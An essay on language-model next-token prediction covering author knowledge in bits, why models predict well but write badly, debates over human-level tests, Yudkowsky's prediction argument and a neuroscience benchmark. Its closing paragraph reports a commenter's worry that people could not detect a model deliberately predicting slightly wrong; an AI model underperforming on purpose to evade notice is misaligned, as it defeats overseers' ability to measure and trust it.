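Suppose a reader has reached the words "The council voted to" in a newspaper report and thinks the council is equally likely to have approved the plan or turned it down. The reporter writes "approve" 90% of the time and "accept" 10% of the time if the plan passed, and "reject" 90% and "dismiss" 10% if it failed. An ideal reader who knows these habits would give the four words probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05, which is an entropy of 1.47 bits. The reporter was at the meeting and knows the result, so only two words are possible and the entropy is 0.47 bits.

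In general, let T be the next token, C the text so far, and K what the author knows or intends. Then

H(T | C) = H(T | C, K) + I(T; K | C)

The last term is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing K reduces uncertainty about T. It is zero if the author's knowledge makes no difference to the next token. Otherwise it is positive, and the author's floor is below the floor for outsiders.

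Mutual information is symmetric, so the one bit that the reporter has in advance is the same bit that readers learn about the vote when they reach the word "approve". If K is fixed before the writing starts, the author's total advantage in predicting a whole text equals the information readers gain about K by reading it.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, approach the same gap from the reader's side. In their model, a speaker in some situation intends a meaning and chooses words for it, and a listener tries to recover the meaning. One of their examples is Wittgenstein's builder, who shouts "Slab!" and means that a coworker should bring him one. The uncertainty of somebody who has only the words is made up of two parts:

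uncertainty given the words = uncertainty given the words and the situation + what the situation would resolve

From this sum they derive an upper limit on how often any system that sees only the words can recover the intended meaning. The limit applies even to a perfect learner with unlimited text. It probably matters less for a long essay than for a shout on a building site, because the essay's earlier pages supply much of the situation. The theorem supports the idea that authors know things outsiders can't fully recover, but it doesn't quantify that knowledge in bits for ordinary prose.

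A lower floor doesn't guarantee that the author wins, because a predictor's loss also includes its errors:

author's loss = H(T | C, K) + author's error

model's loss = H(T | C) + model's error

The author predicts better than the model only if the author's error exceeds the model's by less than the mutual information, which is one bit in the council example. Suppose the reporter, asked for odds, gives "approve" and "accept" 0.3 each and spreads the rest over other verbs. The reporter's loss is then 1.74 bits, worse than the ideal reader's 1.47, even though the reporter knows how the vote went. People who misjudge the odds of words in a stranger's text may also misjudge them in their own. Knowing the message also helps little in predicting commas or whether "which" or "that" comes next.

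To test this directly, an experimenter could delete words from people's own writing and ask both the writers and a model to restore them, showing both the same remaining text. The experimenter would have to separate knowledge of the meaning from memory of the wording, since someone who finished an essay yesterday may remember it. Interrupting writers mid-sentence would reduce that problem.

### Why GPT-2 can predict well and write badly

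Someone can write more coherent text than a model without being better at predicting text, as simple arithmetic shows. Some of the people Shlegeris and colleagues spoke to expected humans to predict text better than GPT-2 because humans write more coherent text.

Suppose a model's probabilities are perfect except that, at every position, it assigns 1% of the total to tokens no person would write there. The true token then has 99% of its proper probability, so the loss rises by −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits per token. If the model writes a 500-token text, about a page, by picking each token at random according to these probabilities, the chance that the text contains no such errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

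| Probability given to impossible tokens | Extra log loss per token | Share of 500-token texts with no such error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 bits | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 bits | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.00014 bits | 95% |

If a model gives absurd tokens a 1% chance at each position, the average page it writes has five of them. GPT-Neo-125M's loss on held-out text was about 1.2 bits higher than GPT-J's, which is more than 80 times the loss added by that 1%. A model can therefore have much lower log loss than human readers and still put an absurd token on almost every page it writes.

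The 1% is an illustration, and nobody measured it for GPT-2. Developers can also stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens when it writes, which removes many of the absurd ones. The calculation shows only that a model can predict well and still write badly.

Errors may also lead to further errors. In a prediction test, the true token replaces a wrong guess, but a model generating text continues from its own mistakes. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* attributed this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and gave the example of chess commentary. If a model writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, it carries on as if the capture had happened, and its text drifts further from anything in a chess book. Another commenter expected the opposite, because a model's output is optimised to resemble ordinary text, while the prompts people type are not. They suggested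 having ChatGPT play several games in a row to see whether the later ones were worse. The figures in the table assume that errors occur independently, so they don't depend on who was right.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a predictor has to estimate the probability of every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one good one. The original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, adds that a predictor must use part of its capacity for "high-frequency" features, which help it guess tokens but don't affect whether people find a text coherent. On this account, a model of the same size trained only to continue text sensibly would write better but predict worse.

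Suppose half of all writers put "percent" at some point in a text and half put "per cent". A model that gives these spellings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss 0.74 bits higher than necessary at that point, though no reader of its output would notice anything wrong. This error adds as much loss as putting 1% of the probability on absurd tokens at about 50 positions. Correcting the spelling estimate would therefore reduce the training loss more than eliminating the absurd tokens at any one position.

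The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They didn't measure how GPT-2 divides its capacity, or train a second model for coherence alone. A small model may also write badly simply because keeping a long text consistent is hard.

### Whether writing is the proper test

Matthew Barnett, who commented on the 2022 post, thought that a model should count as human-level when a judge could no longer reliably tell a long passage by the model from a real one. Such a model could replace human writers. The researchers answered that they had wanted to compare people and models on the models' training task.

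Barnett mainly objected to the post's description of models as "wildly superhuman at language modeling", which he thought most readers would take as a claim about writing. He argued that if engineers train a robot to play tennis by having it emulate expert players, most people would say it has reached human level when it plays as well as they do, not when it predicts an expert's next muscle movement better than people can. One of the researchers replied that "language modeling" is a reasonable name for learning the probabilities of language, and that some language models, such as BERT, can't really be used to write.

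Barnett then argued that language models are, formally, probability distributions over whole texts, so a test should use whole texts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that using longer texts doesn't change the ranking of humans and models, because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. He considered writing a novel a different task from predicting its text.

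Barnett responded by reversing the measure. Instead of asking how probable human texts are according to the model, he asked how probable the model's texts are among those humans write. An expert who writes an article is almost certain to produce something a human would write, whereas a model of 2022 would lose the thread in a way no human would. In symbols, if p is the distribution of human texts and m that of the person or model being tested,

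log loss = −Σ p(x) × log₂ m(x)

Barnett's measure = −Σ m(x) × log₂ p(x)

Log loss is high if humans write texts that m did not expect, while Barnett's measure is high if m produces texts humans don't write. Suppose that only three texts are possible, and that humans write A half of the time, B half of the time and C never:

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Log loss | Barnett's measure |
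|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 1.01 bits | infinite |
| Writer | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 1 bit |

The predictor predicts what humans write almost exactly but produces nonsense once in a hundred attempts, while the writer never does but is unaware that B exists. Lower is better on both measures, so each beats the other on one of them by an unlimited margin. Barnett conceded that people would probably have a very high log loss on whole texts, because many kinds of text wouldn't occur to them.

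Nobody can calculate Barnett's measure directly, because the true distribution of human texts is unknown. As he noted, a newly written article has a probability of zero in any existing collection, whoever wrote it. He wanted human judges because estimating p with another language model would favour machine-written text, since both models would overlook the same lapses in coherence. Shah doubted that he could pass as a typical Internet writer, because a judge who learned over time would come to recognise his style. The writer in the table has the same problem, because a judge who sees Text A five times in a row will become suspicious even though the text is perfectly human.

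Barnett finally narrowed the test to articles by Shah. He expected models to be better than Shah at predicting the next character but worse at producing whole articles. The first expectation is one of the few claims in the discussion about an author predicting their own words, and the formal argument doesn't settle it. The answer depends on whether Shah's knowledge of what he means improves prediction by more bits than a model's better estimates of his habits.

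Shah's answer was about whole articles. He wrote, "But a model can never be better than me at this task!" If the task is to sample accurately from what a person produces, that person is perfect at it by definition, and a machine can at best match them.

He is right about tests of resemblance, but a test of quality doesn't limit a model to the author's level. The robot in Barnett's example can beat its teachers because the score in tennis doesn't depend on moving like them. Similarly, a judge could find a model's explanation clearer than the author's, or a mathematician could find its proof correct where the author's has a gap. Determining whether a model exceeds authors at writing requires tests like these rather than log loss.

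### Yudkowsky's argument about the limit

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (8 April 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued against the view that a model trained to predict human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. His argument concerns what very good prediction would require, not what models could do at the time.

One example is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Its author can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write down 8,633. A predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes have several hundred digits, the author's computer can still multiply them in an instant, but the predictor has no known practical way to factor the product.

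Yudkowsky argues that ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A predictor has to forecast results that scientists copied from an experiment. Predicting which slip a person will make requires knowing that person well, though the person makes it without trying. Someone who can predict those slips could reproduce them when playing the person on stage, without being as prone to error. A rapper may work on a verse for an hour, while the model has one pass through its layers for each token.

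In his last example, somebody makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no effort, but a mind that heard the first three words and gave "mongo" a probability of 20% would have to understand a great deal about the speaker.

These examples combine two kinds of difficulty. The factors of 8,633 follow from the number, so the answer has zero entropy (apart from the order of the factors) and the predictor needs only computation to find it. An invented word may not follow from anything the predictor can see. If the speaker picked "mongo" at random from five candidates, the lowest expected loss for an outsider is 2.3 bits. Greater ability can bring a predictor closer to an outsider's floor, but going below it requires the author's private knowledge.

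Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is a harder task than being an actual human. He also thought it would be surprising if a system trained on such a different task ended up thinking as humans do.

One critic called it a type error to compare the difficulty of being human with that of predicting text. The human brain is also a predictor, of signals from its senses, and predicting those perfectly would be as hard as predicting the Internet perfectly. The critic therefore argued that difficulties can be compared only at stated levels of performance. It is unclear whether functioning as a typical person is harder or easier than predicting text as well as GPT-4, since people can do the first but not the second.

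In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the two tasks can't be ranked in the abstract. He said he had meant only to answer people who thought that imitating human text could never require abilities humans lack. A later reviewer accepted this point but objected that the essay's title and ending also claim that GPTs *are* predictors and that their task is harder than the human one.

The critic also accepted the remaining, narrower claim that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, because log loss keeps falling as the predictor gets better. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against treating the smartest human authors as a ceiling.

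Training that rewards an ability doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it. One commenter saw no reason to think that models of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever predict that well. Another expected training to improve the model on the many easier passages and make it memorise the ones it couldn't work out. A third reported that GPT, asked for the hash of a word (a code that a program computes from it), produced a string with the right length and kind of characters that was otherwise nonsense.

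Suppose one token in 10,000 can be predicted only with a difficult calculation, and that a model without this ability gives it a probability of one in a million. The model's loss on each such token is about 20 bits, but this adds only 0.002 bits per token to its average loss, about a seventh of what the absurd tokens added in the earlier example. A model could therefore have an excellent average loss without being able to do the calculation, and training would provide only a weak signal for learning it.

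The small model GPT-Neo-125M guessed more tokens correctly than any player in the Redwood game. Knowledge of word frequencies and exact recall could account for much of such a lead, so beating readers doesn't require superior reasoning. Small models' wins over readers also don't show what near-perfect prediction would require, because these models are far from it. GPT-J's lower loss on the same kind of text implies that GPT-Neo-125M was still more than one bit per token above the lowest possible loss.

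The reviewer who criticised the essay's title thought the limits of a model trained only on human text had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback.

### Neuroscientists against models

Much of the models' lead in the token games could come from better guesses about wording. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a task that depends more on content. Neuroscientists altered copies of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 so that each reported a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They kept the background and methods the same. Experts and models then had to pick the original from each pair. A model's choice was the version with the lower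 perplexity.

| | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| 171 neuroscience experts | 63.4% |
| Experts, only answers with self-rated expertise in the top 20% | 66.2% |
| 15 language models, average | 81.4% |

The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods, not just detecting clumsy edits. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none, and the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Versions tuned for conversation scored two to four percentage points below their base models.

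The experts in this study were readers. The scientists who ran an experiment would pick out their own abstract almost every time, because they know what they found. Most experts lacked that private knowledge and found the choice difficult, so the models' 81% doesn't show that they exceed the authors. The authors also wrote each abstract after they had the results, so the background may contain hints about them. Experts and models saw the same hints, which keeps the comparison fair, but both might score lower if they had to forecast from a plan written before the experiment.

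The models' success doesn't require expert reasoning either. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) further trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63.5%, level with the experts. A model of the same size trained only on those papers, with a tokenizer built for them, scored 63%. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the match is approximate. The researchers suggest that statistical patterns in the literature may be enough for this performance.

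*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards still did very well on the same test. They did not need to read an experiment in the order a scientist would describe it. The patterns they learned may still contain real knowledge of neuroscience, since a model that can predict which results tend to follow which methods has learned something about the brain.

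People and models also seemed to find different questions hard. The average rank correlation between a model's difficulty with each question and the experts' was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Some of that gap must be noise, because only about five experts answered each question. But Luo, Rechardt and colleagues report that combining human and model judgments gave better results than either alone, which would not happen if the models' judgments already contained all the information in the experts' judgments.

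### What the researchers inferred about interpretability

Shlegeris and colleagues cite a suggestion by Chris Olah, a leading figure in the study of what happens inside models, that models may become easier to interpret as they approach human ability and harder again once they exceed it. Since even small models already beat people at next-token prediction, the researchers conclude that anyone who studies such a model should expect it to have learned things about text that they don't know. One of the researchers added in the comments that these models probably contain "alien abstractions" that people can't easily understand, whereas models that predicted text about as well as people might contain mainly the crisp abstractions that people find useful.

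The first conclusion is sound for large models, and Roger's later doubts about GPT-2-small weaken it only for the smallest. The second has weaker support, because a model can outscore humans without using concepts that are foreign to them. GPT-2 recalls repeated passages far better than humans can, but the attention heads that copy earlier text follow a simple rule. Knowing how often writers choose "percent" over "per cent" doesn't require foreign concepts either. To judge how hard a model will be to interpret, researchers would need to know which abilities produce its lead, and prediction scores don't distinguish between them.

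Another commenter on the post concluded from playing the game that people are so much worse than models at the task that they can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is really trying to predict the next token or doing something that only looks like it. People would not notice if a model were deliberately slightly wrong, although measuring its log loss on known text could still reveal this.
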